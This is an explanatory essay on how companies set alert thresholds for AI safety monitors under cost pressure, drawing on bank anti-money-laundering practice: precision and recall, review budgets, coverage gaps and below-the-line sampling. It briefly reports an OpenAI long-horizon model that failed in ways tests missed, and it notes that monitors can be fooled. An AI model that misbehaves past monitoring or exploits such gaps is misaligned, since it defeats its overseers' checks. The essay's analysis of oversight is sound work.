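# Who should set alert thresholds on AI safety monitors under cost pressure

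## Alert thresholds in banks and in AI systems

An AI safety monitor is software that scores a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm. When a score passes a set value, called the alert threshold, the monitor raises an alert, which sends the event to a person or another system for review. Some monitors also pause or block the event in the meantime. AI companies run this software on their customers' traffic and on their own models at work. Review costs money, and raising the threshold reduces that cost by sending fewer harmless events to reviewers, but it also lets more harmful events go unreviewed.

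Banks have faced the same choice for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules require US banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury, and to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on activity they suspect is criminal. Staff at a large bank can't read every payment, so software screens them first, a process called transaction monitoring. Financial firms filed about 4.8 million SARs and about 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in 2025, according to a letter from two members of Congress summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026).

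### One deposit through a bank

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that the joint council of US banking regulators publishes for its examiners, gives an example of a useful filter. The filter adds up each customer's smaller cash deposits over fifteen days and raises an alert when the total reaches $30,000. A shopkeeper who deposited $3,000 in cash ten times in that period would trigger an alert, even if no single deposit looked unusual. A big bank runs many such rules at once. It may also run an adaptive system, which compares an account with its own past or with similar customers and flags departures from the pattern.

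The alert goes to a reviewer, who opens the customer's file and compares the deposits with the business the customer described. If there is an ordinary explanation, such as the customer running a shop that takes mostly cash, the reviewer closes the alert. Otherwise, the alert becomes a case. An investigator gathers more of the account's history, searches outside sources and writes a recommendation. Then one person in some banks, or a committee in others, decides whether to file a SAR.

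The bank then has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, this period begins only when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, not when the software raises the alert. An unopened alert is therefore not yet late under the filing rule, although examiners expect banks to finish reviews within a reasonable time. The law forbids the bank to tell the shopkeeper that it has filed.

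A decision not to file may leave less of a record. The examiners' manual encourages banks to record their reasons, but the agencies said in October 2025 that no rule requires them to, in answers published by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025). FFIEC has examiners follow an alert through the entire process, but how much they can learn from a closed alert depends on which records the bank chose to keep.

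### One session through an AI monitor

A user asks an AI agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs, to find out where a woman works. The monitor scores the session 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the next hour, the user asks for her home address, the time she leaves in the morning and the evenings when she is alone. The score rises to 0.84. The company has set its alert threshold at 0.80, so the monitor raises an alert, the agent pauses, and a slower, more capable model reads the whole conversation. That model can let the session continue, block the answer or refer the case to a person.

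This example is also invented, but companies do build their monitors in stages like these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring system, from probes that read a model's internal activity up to a human response.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after a ChatGPT user's activity is flagged. Trained staff read the activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the flag, send it on for closer human review, or find a violation, for which the company may ban the account. The user can appeal. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI adds that a single message may look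 harmless when a long conversation does not. The bank in the first example adds up ten deposits for the same reason.

Bank alerts and AI monitors take effect at different points. A customer's money stays in the account while the bank reviews an alert, and a false alarm takes some staff time but usually doesn't affect the customer. An AI monitor can stop an answer before anyone receives it. This makes it more useful for preventing harm, but a false alarm may immediately block an innocent user's answer.

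### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 sessions in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The counts at the threshold its owner has chosen might be as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| No alert | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is how common harmful events are among all events, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, 1,998 out of 99,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are harmful events, 80 out of 2,078, or about 3.8%. Reviewers at this company open about 26 alerts for each harmful session they find.

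That last figure surprises people, because a monitor that catches four-fifths of the harm and wrongly flags only one harmless session in fifty sounds rather good. The cause is the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, harmless sessions are so numerous that false alerts on even 2% of them far outnumber the true alerts. If harm were ten times as common, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 29%. Low precision therefore does not prove that somebody set the threshold badly, and an owner who judges a monitor by precision alone always has a reason to raise the threshold, regardless of the effect on recall.

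Reviewers fill in the top row of the table as part of their ordinary work of reading alerts. The row below stays empty unless the company pays someone to read a sample of sessions that raised no alert. A company can therefore know its monitor's precision accurately and have very little idea of its recall.

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines. If the company in the example ran 125,000 sessions that day and 25,000 of them bypassed the monitor, coverage was 80%. Assuming harm was equally common in the unexamined sessions, there were 125 harmful sessions and the monitor caught 80 of them, or 64%. No change of threshold would have caught the 25 harmful sessions that bypassed the monitor. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, published by EconoTimes, reported that OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, said its monitoring covered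 most internal and external uses and all internal uses that involve tools. Because "most" is imprecise, a large share of the other uses could still be unmonitored.

Moving a threshold only trades recall against false alarms, whereas a better monitor can improve one without worsening the other. An image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material seems to do this. In early tests with partner companies, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. These figures are consistent, since the same number of true hits among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. They don't show how many abusive images were missed by both the new tool and whatever it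 was compared with, so recall is unknown.

Bare totals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of users or conversations behind the figure. If the total rose, an outsider could not tell whether the cause was more violence, more users or a lower threshold.

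### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word covers three separate settings, and people who argue about one of them often have another in mind.

In banking law, a threshold is the amount of money above which a bank must file a report. Cash transactions over $10,000 require a report whether or not anything looks wrong. For suspicious activity, the threshold is generally $5,000, rising to $25,000 when the bank can't identify a suspect, and there is no minimum for crimes by the bank's own insiders. These amounts are a political matter, and the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a bill in the 119th U.S. Congress, would raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers urged the head of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau to raise it. A letter summarised by Orrick cites a finding by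 Congress's audit office that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports.

A bank's management chooses the alert threshold in its monitor. Copying the legal reporting threshold into the software is a mistake. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter flags customers only when their cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Launderers know the legal threshold and split their deposits to stay below it, a practice called structuring, so the filter misses the people it is meant to find. According to Federal Reserve guidance, structuring can occur without any transaction above $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. The bank in the shopkeeper's case needed a rule that could detect deposits of $3,000.

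A separate threshold determines when a human acts on an alert. For a bank, this is a standard of belief, since it must file a report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of sufficient size is illicit. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard is of the same type, though the company wrote it for itself. The massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada showed how far such a standard can be from the alert threshold. OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account in 2025 and banned it, but judged that the case did not meet its standard for telling the police. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that relies on CBS News for these facts, argues for a lower standard of escalation. A more sensitive monitor would have changed nothing here, because the monitor had already raised the alert and a person had already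 taken some action on it.

Some of these standards are not public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported two conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the company had published no threshold for either report.

### The monitors in commercial use

The most familiar AI monitors filter customers' requests and the model's answers. A filter scores one piece of text or one image, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. A conversation may pass through more than one filter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describe the company's own monitoring and the moderation tools it gives outside developers, who can run them on their own users and decide what to do with the result.

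Agents need a different kind of monitor because the harm may lie in what the model does rather than in what it writes to the user. These monitors score commands, file changes and web requests, either one step at a time or as a whole course of action. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-release tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model and restored it, to a limited extent, only after adding monitoring of the whole course of action, new tests and further alignment work.

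Account-level review gathers flags about one customer across many conversations, and its consequences for that person range from a temporary suspension to a permanent ban and a report to the police. Technopolis News reported that ChatGPT now suspends an account for 24 hours when its user seeks material that sexualises children, and that repeat offenders risk losing the account permanently. Account-level review is the kind of AI company monitoring most like a bank's, because both examine a customer's history and can lead to a report to the authorities.

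### Who has a stake in the setting

The developer builds the model and commonly runs its own monitors. The deployer puts the model into a product or service, and may add filters or adjust those it has bought. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models. One session can therefore involve three companies, and outsiders can't easily tell which of them chose the threshold that applied.

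The threshold determines the reviewers' workload. If it drops and nobody hires more staff, each alert gets less attention. Users bear the burden of false alarms, and many object to the scrutiny itself. When OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer threats to the police, Al-Sibai, writing for the magazine *Futurism*, described people as "incensed". Possible victims would mostly gain from a lower threshold, but they have no contract with the company, and the woman whose address the user wanted does not know there is a threshold she could complain about. Regulators want to hear of serious harm, but they also have to read the reports, and the 5.4% figure for cash reports suggests that when there are too many filings, most can go unread.

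Of these groups, only the companies normally set the thresholds. A bank's management chooses its alert thresholds and pays the people who review the alerts, and an AI company that runs its own monitor is in the same position. Raising the threshold cuts review costs immediately, while the additional harm falls largely on other people and may never be discovered because no alert was raised. In banking, examiners oversee that decision by law, and regulators have penalised banks that limited alerts to suit their staffing. For AI monitors, it is less settled whether the party that pays for review should also decide how much there is to review, as it usually does.

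## How a review budget moves a threshold

A company that pays for its own reviews has to decide which events are worth the money. Suppose that one review costs *c*, and that catching a harmful event averts a loss of *L*. If an event has a probability *p* of being harmful, reviewing it averts an expected loss of *pL*. The review is worth its cost when *pL* > *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*L*.

If a review costs $5 and missing a harmful event costs $50,000, the company should review every event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If a miss costs only $500, the cut-off rises to 1 in 100, even with the same monitor and traffic.

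All three quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. The cost *c* should include the trouble that a false alarm causes an innocent user as well as the reviewer's wages. *L* covers only the loss that a review prevents, so it is smaller if reviewers miss harmful events or get to them too late. *p* has to be a probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. When harm is rare, a score of 0.80 may mean only a few per cent chance of harm. To convert scores into probabilities, the company has to know how often events at each score turn out to be harmful. For events below the threshold, that requires reviewing a sample, which banks call below-the-line testing.

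### When staffing sets the threshold

A manager whose budget is already fixed doesn't have to put a price on a missed crime. If the team can read *k* alerts a day, the manager ranks the day's events by score and sends the top *k* for review, which makes the threshold the score of the *k*th event. U.S. Bank similarly used an alert cap to limit its alerts to suit its staff.

This capacity rule has merit, because alerts that nobody reads catch nothing and, if the scores rank events correctly, no other choice of *k* events would catch more harm. But *k* came from a budget, so if traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the threshold rises without anybody deciding to raise it. If harmful events become ten times as common for a week, the team still opens *k* alerts, and some events it would otherwise have reviewed fall below the threshold. A company following the cost rule would review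 more events that week, because more of them would exceed *c*/*L*.

The two rules agree if the company hires reviewers until the least suspicious alert they open has a probability of exactly *c*/*L*. So a company can use the capacity rule and still get a defensible threshold. But whoever sets the headcount also sets the threshold, and that may be a finance department that has never seen an alert.

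### Two settings compared

The figures in this example are all invented. An AI company handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor can run at setting A, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, or at setting B, with 60% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. Each review costs $5. Each missed harmful session costs the company $500 and society as a whole $50,000.

| Per day | Setting A | Setting B | No review |
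|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,090 | 1,060 | 0 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of reviews | $50,450 | $5,300 | $0 |
| Reviews plus misses at $500 | $55,450 | $25,300 | $50,000 |
| Reviews plus misses at $50,000 | $550,450 | $2,005,300 | $5,000,000 |

Setting A costs $45,150 more than setting B and catches 30 more cases, or $1,505 per extra catch. A company that loses $500 per miss will pick B, and would even prefer no review to paying for A. Picking B saves the company about $30,000 a day but leaves society about $1.45 million a day worse off than A would.

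The *c*/*L* rule gives the same result. Moving from B to A adds 9,030 alerts, of which 30 are harmful, or about 0.33%. That is below the company's cut-off of 1% and far above society's cut-off of 0.01%.

The company should compare *L* with the cost of the extra catches, not with the average cost of a catch. Setting B gives 60 catches at about $88 each, and setting A gives 30 more at $1,505 each. A company that valued a catch at $1,000 would pay more for each of those 30 than it was worth, though A might look worthwhile at an average of about $561 per catch.

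The same calculation can be run in reverse, from a company's threshold to the value it implicitly places on a catch. A company that stops at B is acting as if a catch were worth less than $1,505, regardless of its published safety policies. An outsider with access to the alerts near the threshold could work this out without asking the company for a value of *L*, even if the company had used the capacity rule and never thought about *L*.

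### Whose loss counts

A company would lose much less than society does, mostly because the victims are other people. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, includes this gap in an economic model of the fight against money laundering. Society gains when the government prosecutes a launderer, but the bank that handled the money gains nothing. The bank faces a fine only if the government successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

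The low odds of being found out could produce the whole gap in the example. If the company were liable for the full $50,000, but victims or regulators traced only one missed case in a hundred back to it, its expected loss per miss would be $500. In US banking, penalties are rare and large. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, lists three civil penalties for the year, totaling over $1.3 billion. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. Other agencies fine banks too, so penalties are more common than FinCEN's count, but a compliance manager could easily go a whole career without seeing one.

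Blame may also come years after the company pays its reviewers, in the form of a lawsuit or a fine. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $50,000 loss five years from now counts as about $31,000 today. An executive who expects to have left by then may give it very little weight.

A large enough penalty could close the gap. If only one miss in a hundred is discovered, the penalty for that miss would have to be $5 million for the company to treat each miss as a $50,000 loss. Penalties that large can cause a different problem.

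### Crying wolf

Takáts's model, published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011, covers the last stage of a bank's process, when it decides whether to report a customer to the government. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to pay the further cost of filing a report. The report can't convey how suspicious the bank is, and nobody can verify afterwards what the bank knew. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, but never fines it for reporting an innocent customer.

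The bank's best choice is then another case of the *c*/*L* rule. It files a report when the probability of laundering exceeds the cost of a report divided by the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. As the fine grows, the cut-off falls, until the bank reports every transaction, whether the signal is low or high. The government then knows no more than it would with no reports.

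Invented numbers put through Takáts's formulas illustrate the damage. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. A high signal then means a 50% chance of laundering, and a low signal about a 1.2% chance. Assume also that, given investigation costs, the government does best to investigate each transaction just enough that its chance of finding the truth equals the probability that the transaction is laundering. If the bank reports only high signals, the government uncovers about 45% of the laundering. If the bank reports everything, the government has to spread its effort evenly and uncovers 10%. It would uncover the same share if the bank reported nothing, but the bank has now paid for monitoring and paperwork. With monitoring and filing at $100 each, the bank reports selectively only if the fine is between roughly $107,500 and $672,400.

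Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first and then fall, which Takáts calls an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once rates are too high. He recommends lower fines, or charging banks a fee for each report, since every report makes the others less useful. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder anyway, and a bank that doesn't report is already more likely to be caught.

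Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse, because the cost of filing discourages banks from reporting low signals. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, that put the average time to complete a suspicious activity report (SAR) at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. AI agents could do much of this work, so the cost may soon drop. One practitioner quoted in Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* expects the agents to guarantee more SARs, though not necessarily better ones.

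Takáts offers US figures that fit this argument. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. The argument also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed constant, and nobody can measure that amount well.

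Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested this more carefully and found that inspections increased reporting without lowering its quality. They followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013, and compared the change in reporting at the 325 that were inspected with the change at similar banks that were not. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports. The Italian agency that receives the reports rates each one for risk, and by its ratings an inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-risk reports and about 1.7 more high-risk reports a quarter. Almost all of the effect came from inspections that ended in formal action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

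This is good evidence that moderate pressure works, as Takáts's model also predicts, but weaker evidence about very heavy penalties. The median bank in the sample filed two reports a quarter, and a reprimand is much milder than the fines that worried Takáts. Italian banks also rate the risk of each report from 1 to 5, so the government receives more than a yes or no. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, one of the two authorities whose inspections they were assessing. Gara and colleagues also cite a less encouraging comparison, by Unger and van Waarden, of the US and the Netherlands after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors preferred to educate banks, but only more numerous in the US, where sanctions were harsher.

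An AI company that faced heavy penalties for every threat it failed to report to the police, and none for reporting harmless cases, would be in much the same position as Takáts's bank. It could limit the damage by rating each report, as is the practice in Italy, so that the police could at least start with those the company thought most serious.

### How many bank alerts lead to anything

In 2017, nineteen large US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. That is about one SAR for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about a median of 4% of SARs, so perhaps one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. This estimate is rough, because some SARs start with a tip from staff and a median is not an overall rate. The Bank Policy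 Institute also lobbies for lighter rules, and its count leaves out SARs that investigators used without contacting the bank.

The same banks spent about $2.4 billion on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. At the median rate, about 25,600 of their SARs drew an inquiry, so the banks spent at most about $94,000 on each. This is an upper limit because the money also paid for cash reports, customer checks and other work. Whether it is too much depends on *L*, since $94,000 would be little to spend on finding a trafficking ring but far too much to spend on a shopkeeper's untidy deposits.

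FinCEN has an interest in showing that the reports are useful, and its figures look far better, largely because they measure shares of investigations rather than shares of reports. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators had at least one report on the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Reports can figure in a high share of investigations even if those reports are a tiny share of all that are filed. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes include about 20,000 SARs that named FBI subjects, or roughly 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. That percentage is certainly too low as an estimate of how many SARs matter, because the FBI is only one user of the database and a SAR may become important years after a bank files it.

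FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 91% of those who query the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that law enforcement will always value more information over less, which seems right. The survey also doesn't measure how many reports nobody opened. The best measure of the reports' value would be a count of the investigations and convictions that came from them, but no such count exists for the government as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has asked the Justice Department to develop a way to produce one and told FinCEN to make its surveys more reliable.

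The 5.4% figure quoted earlier, from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), is the share of cash reports that law enforcement opened in searches through FinCEN's own portal over ten years. Banks file these reports whether or not they suspect anything, so the figure is no guide to SARs. But the cash reports show how strongly volume can respond to a threshold. GAO calculated that if the $10,000 threshold had kept pace with inflation since 1972, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

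The *c*/*L* rule calls for many fruitless reviews when harm is rare and serious, so none of these figures proves that banks set their alert thresholds too low. How examiners judge banks is a better reason to suspect it. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to a Senate committee in 2018, Baer complained on behalf of the banks that examiners look at countable things such as the number of alerts and SARs, and don't know of the cases in which a report helped. If he is right, banks have a motive to produce alerts and reports whether or not they are likely to find anything. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by the law firm Adams & Reese, describes many of the resulting reports as resting mainly on cash activity or on unusual but lawful conduct, and often leaving out what investigators needed. Reducing unnecessary filings was one aim of the answers US regulators issued in October 2025, according to Norton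 Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*.

### What else a budget can cut

A company that has promised not to change its threshold can still save money on reviews. The table uses the same invented AI company, which keeps setting A throughout, and includes setting B for comparison.

| Change | Cost of reviews per day | Harmful sessions caught per day |
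|---|---|---|
| Setting A, every alert reviewed | $50,450 | 90 |
| Monitor only half of sessions | $25,225 | 45 |
| Review a random tenth of alerts | $5,045 | 9 |
| Let a cheap model sort the alerts first | about $5,930 | about 86 |
| Review 1,060 alerts a day in order of arrival | $5,300 | about 9, increasingly late |
| Setting B, every alert reviewed | $5,300 | 60 |

Cutting coverage costs nearly five times as much as setting B and catches fewer cases. This shortfall is easy to overlook because recall on the sessions that the monitor does examine is still 90%. The results would be better if the company could tell in advance which half of its traffic was safer, but it would need evidence for that.

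Reviewing a random tenth of the alerts is even worse because it ignores how the scores rank them. Setting B catches more than six times as many cases for about the same money. Random samples are better reserved for measuring the monitor.

The cheap sorting model does best in the table, which assumes in its favour that it costs five cents an alert, passes on 95% of the harmful ones and dismisses 90% of the harmless ones. The company then catches nearly as many cases as under setting A for little more than the cost of setting B. But somebody has to choose the sorting model's own threshold, and a cost-cutter can raise it later. The model may also miss the same kinds of harm as the first monitor, or be easily fooled by the same tricks, in which case it will dismiss more harmful sessions than its tests suggested.

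A company might also switch to a cheaper monitor for reading every session. The incentive is strong because at 10 million sessions a day, even a tenth of a cent per session comes to $10,000, nearly twice the cost of all the reviews under setting B. If the new monitor has lower recall, the company will miss more harm even though its recorded threshold hasn't changed. A score of 0.80 can represent different probabilities on different monitors, so keeping the same threshold doesn't guarantee the same performance.

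Finally, the company can keep every alert and let them wait. If its team reads 1,060 of the 10,090 alerts that arrive each day, the backlog grows by 9,030 a day. After ten days, a new alert waits about 85 days for review. A bank with this backlog isn't yet late under the filing rule. But an AI company that lets the sessions continue while the alerts wait loses its chance to stop them, and its reviewers will read about harm nearly three months after it happened.

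## How banks choose and test a threshold

Supervisors expect a bank to base its alert thresholds on the crimes it is exposed to, and then to check what those thresholds miss. Staff pick a known pattern of laundering, divide the customers into groups, set an initial threshold from past activity and test it on old data. They then review samples of events from above and below the threshold, adjust it, record their reasons and repeat the process some months later. For example, a large bank might want to adopt FFIEC's fifteen-day cash rule for customers that are small shops.

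### From a pattern of crime to a first number

A bank starts with a typology, a known pattern of laundering such as mixing criminal cash into a shop's takings. It uses its own risk assessment, official warnings and past cases to write a rule that doesn't yet include a number. In this example, the rule would flag shops that deposit unusually large amounts of cash. The Dutch central bank published good practices for this work after a public consultation (DNB, 2024). In one, a bank documents which risk each rule addresses, which makes it easier to notice a risk that no rule covers.

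Official warnings are often vague, so somebody has to decide what to count. *JevRisk* (2026) built a set of rules from indicators published by FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency. FINTRAC gives no amount for four of these indicators. One is unrelated people sending e-mail transfers to the same person, but FINTRAC doesn't specify how many people are too many. To detect structuring, *JevRisk* counted cash deposits of at least $9,000 and below $10,000. That is a reasonable reading of the typology, but a shopkeeper who deposited $3,000 ten times would have scored zero.

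The bank then splits its customers into segments. DNB suggests grouping them by characteristics such as sector, legal form, age and income, and setting thresholds from the usual behaviour within each group, so that a child's account and a small business get different thresholds. The bank must judge how finely to split. If a group is too broad, a nail salon's suspicious takings look small beside a supermarket's ordinary ones. A very narrow group has too little data for a stable threshold, and if several of its members launder money, laundering becomes part of the group's usual behaviour.

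The invented bank puts its 41,000 small shops in one segment. Each shop has about 24 fifteen-day periods in a year, so the bank has roughly a million cash totals. It finds that 97% of them are below $30,000 and makes $30,000 its first threshold.

A percentile shows only that a total is unusual. It also fixes the workload, since 3% of a million totals is 30,000 alerts a year, whether or not the shops are honest. A bank that picks the percentile to suit its staffing is therefore following the capacity rule. The percentile doesn't directly give the share of customers a rule will flag. *JevRisk* set three thresholds at the 95th percentile, which were eleven cash deposits, nine people sending transfers and seven people receiving them. These rules flagged 0.9%, 4.0% and 4.5% of customers, respectively. A percentile taken only over customers who use cash would flag a far smaller share of all customers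 than one taken over everybody, so a bank should record which customers it counted.

Before the rule goes live, the bank runs it on last year's transactions at several possible thresholds. This back-test shows how many alerts each threshold would have produced and which past SARs it would have caught. ACIP's *Industry Perspectives on Best Practices* (2024), from a partnership of Singapore's banks and authorities, recommends a separate computing environment with access to real data, where staff can run tests on past data and simulate future activity without affecting the live system. CBUAE's *Transaction Monitoring Methods*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, calls for banks to look for gaps in coverage at this stage.

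DNB describes a back-test that starts from transactions the bank learned of some other way, such as through a teller's tip, and checks whether the monitor would have caught them. These cases are valuable because they don't depend on the old threshold. In another DNB example, a bank read about a laundering case in the press and checked its own payments to the country involved. Several customers had sent many payments there in a short time without raising an alert, so the bank changed its rules and considered whether to report the payments.

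### Sampling below the line

Cases like these show that a monitor misses something, but not how much. To estimate that, the bank needs below-the-line testing. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines this in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* as lowering the thresholds to find where the system may be missing suspicious activity. The invented bank lowers its threshold to $20,000 on last year's data and finds another 40,000 events. Its investigators review a random sample of 500 as if they were alerts and conclude that the bank should have reported 15 of them.

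The 15 reportable events are 3% of the sample of 500, which implies about 1,200 missed reports in the whole band if each event would have led to its own report. A different sample would have given a different estimate, so the bank needs a range. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is about 1.7%, the rate at which a sample of 500 would contain 15 or more reportable events only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 4.9%, the rate at which it would contain 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That range corresponds to between about 680 and 1,960 missed reports. Reading four times as many events would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the bank found 60 reportable events in a sample of 2,000, the interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.8%.

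If the investigators find nothing, the rate could still be above zero. When a share *p* of events is reportable, the chance that *n* random events include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 500 clean reviews, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%, or 240 missed reports in the band. After 50 clean reviews the limit is about 6%, so a bank that read 50 events and found nothing has not shown that it misses less than the bank that found 15 in 500. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean reviews, which is why very rare AI harms call for other ways of sampling.

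The bank also does above-the-line testing on the alerts just over its threshold, to see whether they are worth the work. It reads 200 alerts with totals between $30,000 and $32,500 and finds that 20, or 10%, deserve a report. It then breaks down its sample of 500 events below the line by amount, to compare them with these alerts.

| Fifteen-day cash total | Events in the year | Sampled | Reportable | Estimated missed reports | Reviews per report |
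|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27,500 to $30,000 | 7,000 | 88 | 7 | 560 | 13 |
| $25,000 to $27,500 | 9,000 | 112 | 4 | 320 | 28 |
| $22,500 to $25,000 | 11,000 | 138 | 3 | 240 | 46 |
| $20,000 to $22,500 | 13,000 | 162 | 1 | 80 | 162 |

In the sample, 8% of events just below the $30,000 threshold were reportable, compared with 10% of those just above it. These rates are similar, so a bank that thinks the alerts above the threshold are worth reading would struggle to explain why it ignores the events just below it.

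The table also helps the bank decide how far to lower the threshold. At $50 a review, going down to $27,500 would cost about $630 for each additional report, the next step about $1,400, and the last about $8,100. The average over the whole band, about $1,700, doesn't show these differences. The bank still has to judge what a report is worth. The figures for each row are also much less certain than the total. Seven finds in 88 are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 16%, so it would help to sample more heavily near the threshold before deciding.

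Tuning can also raise a threshold. In DNB's example, a bank notices that its rule for international transfers produces many more false alarms for transfers within the European Union than for those outside it. The bank checks that the rule would still cover the risk it was written for, then raises the threshold for EU transfers only.

The bank should then record the new threshold, the assumptions behind it and the test results. CBUAE wants banks to document the threshold, the assumptions and that they tested before and after launch, but doesn't specifically ask for the results. It also wants them to review the whole monitoring programme at least once a year. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued its own guidance in September 2018. According to *Guidance for Effective AML/CFT Transaction Monitoring Controls*, a note by the Singapore law firm WongPartnership,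 the central bank had first inspected how well banks' monitoring worked, and its guidance repeated for everyone what it had told the banks it inspected. Changes also need the approval of a compliance officer or a senior manager.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The interval from 680 to 1,960 accounts only for sampling error. The choice of band can mislead much more. If the bank had extended its test down to $10,000, it might have added 160,000 events, of which 0.1% were reportable. The number of missed reports would have risen from 1,200 to 1,360, but the miss rate would have dropped from 3% to 0.7%. A bank can make its miss rate look better by widening the band, or its total by narrowing it, so an honest record includes both figures and the band's limits.

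If launderers knew the threshold and stayed slightly below it, the best place to look for them would be a narrow band just under it. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested for this behavior in real bank data on two kinds of transaction and found no evidence of it. Secrecy may be one reason, since the paper doesn't even name the kinds of transaction, to avoid tipping off criminals. Launderers may also avoid cash deposits altogether, and checking just below a cash threshold would then miss them. DNB's "coverage testing" addresses this by comparing the alerts and reports from each rule with the risks in the bank's assessment. If a serious risk produces hardly any alerts, the bank may be missing a rule.

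Lenient reviewers make a threshold look better than it is. If the investigators recognise only 60% of the events that deserve a report, the 15 they found imply that the sample contains 25. That is 5% of the sample and implies about 2,000 missed reports overall, which is above the top of the interval. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about which events deserve a report. DNB describes a restaurant whose cash deposits jumped above €20,000 in one summer month. The reviewer closed the alert because cash made up its usual share of the restaurant's income and the trade is seasonal, but another reviewer might have asked for the till receipts.

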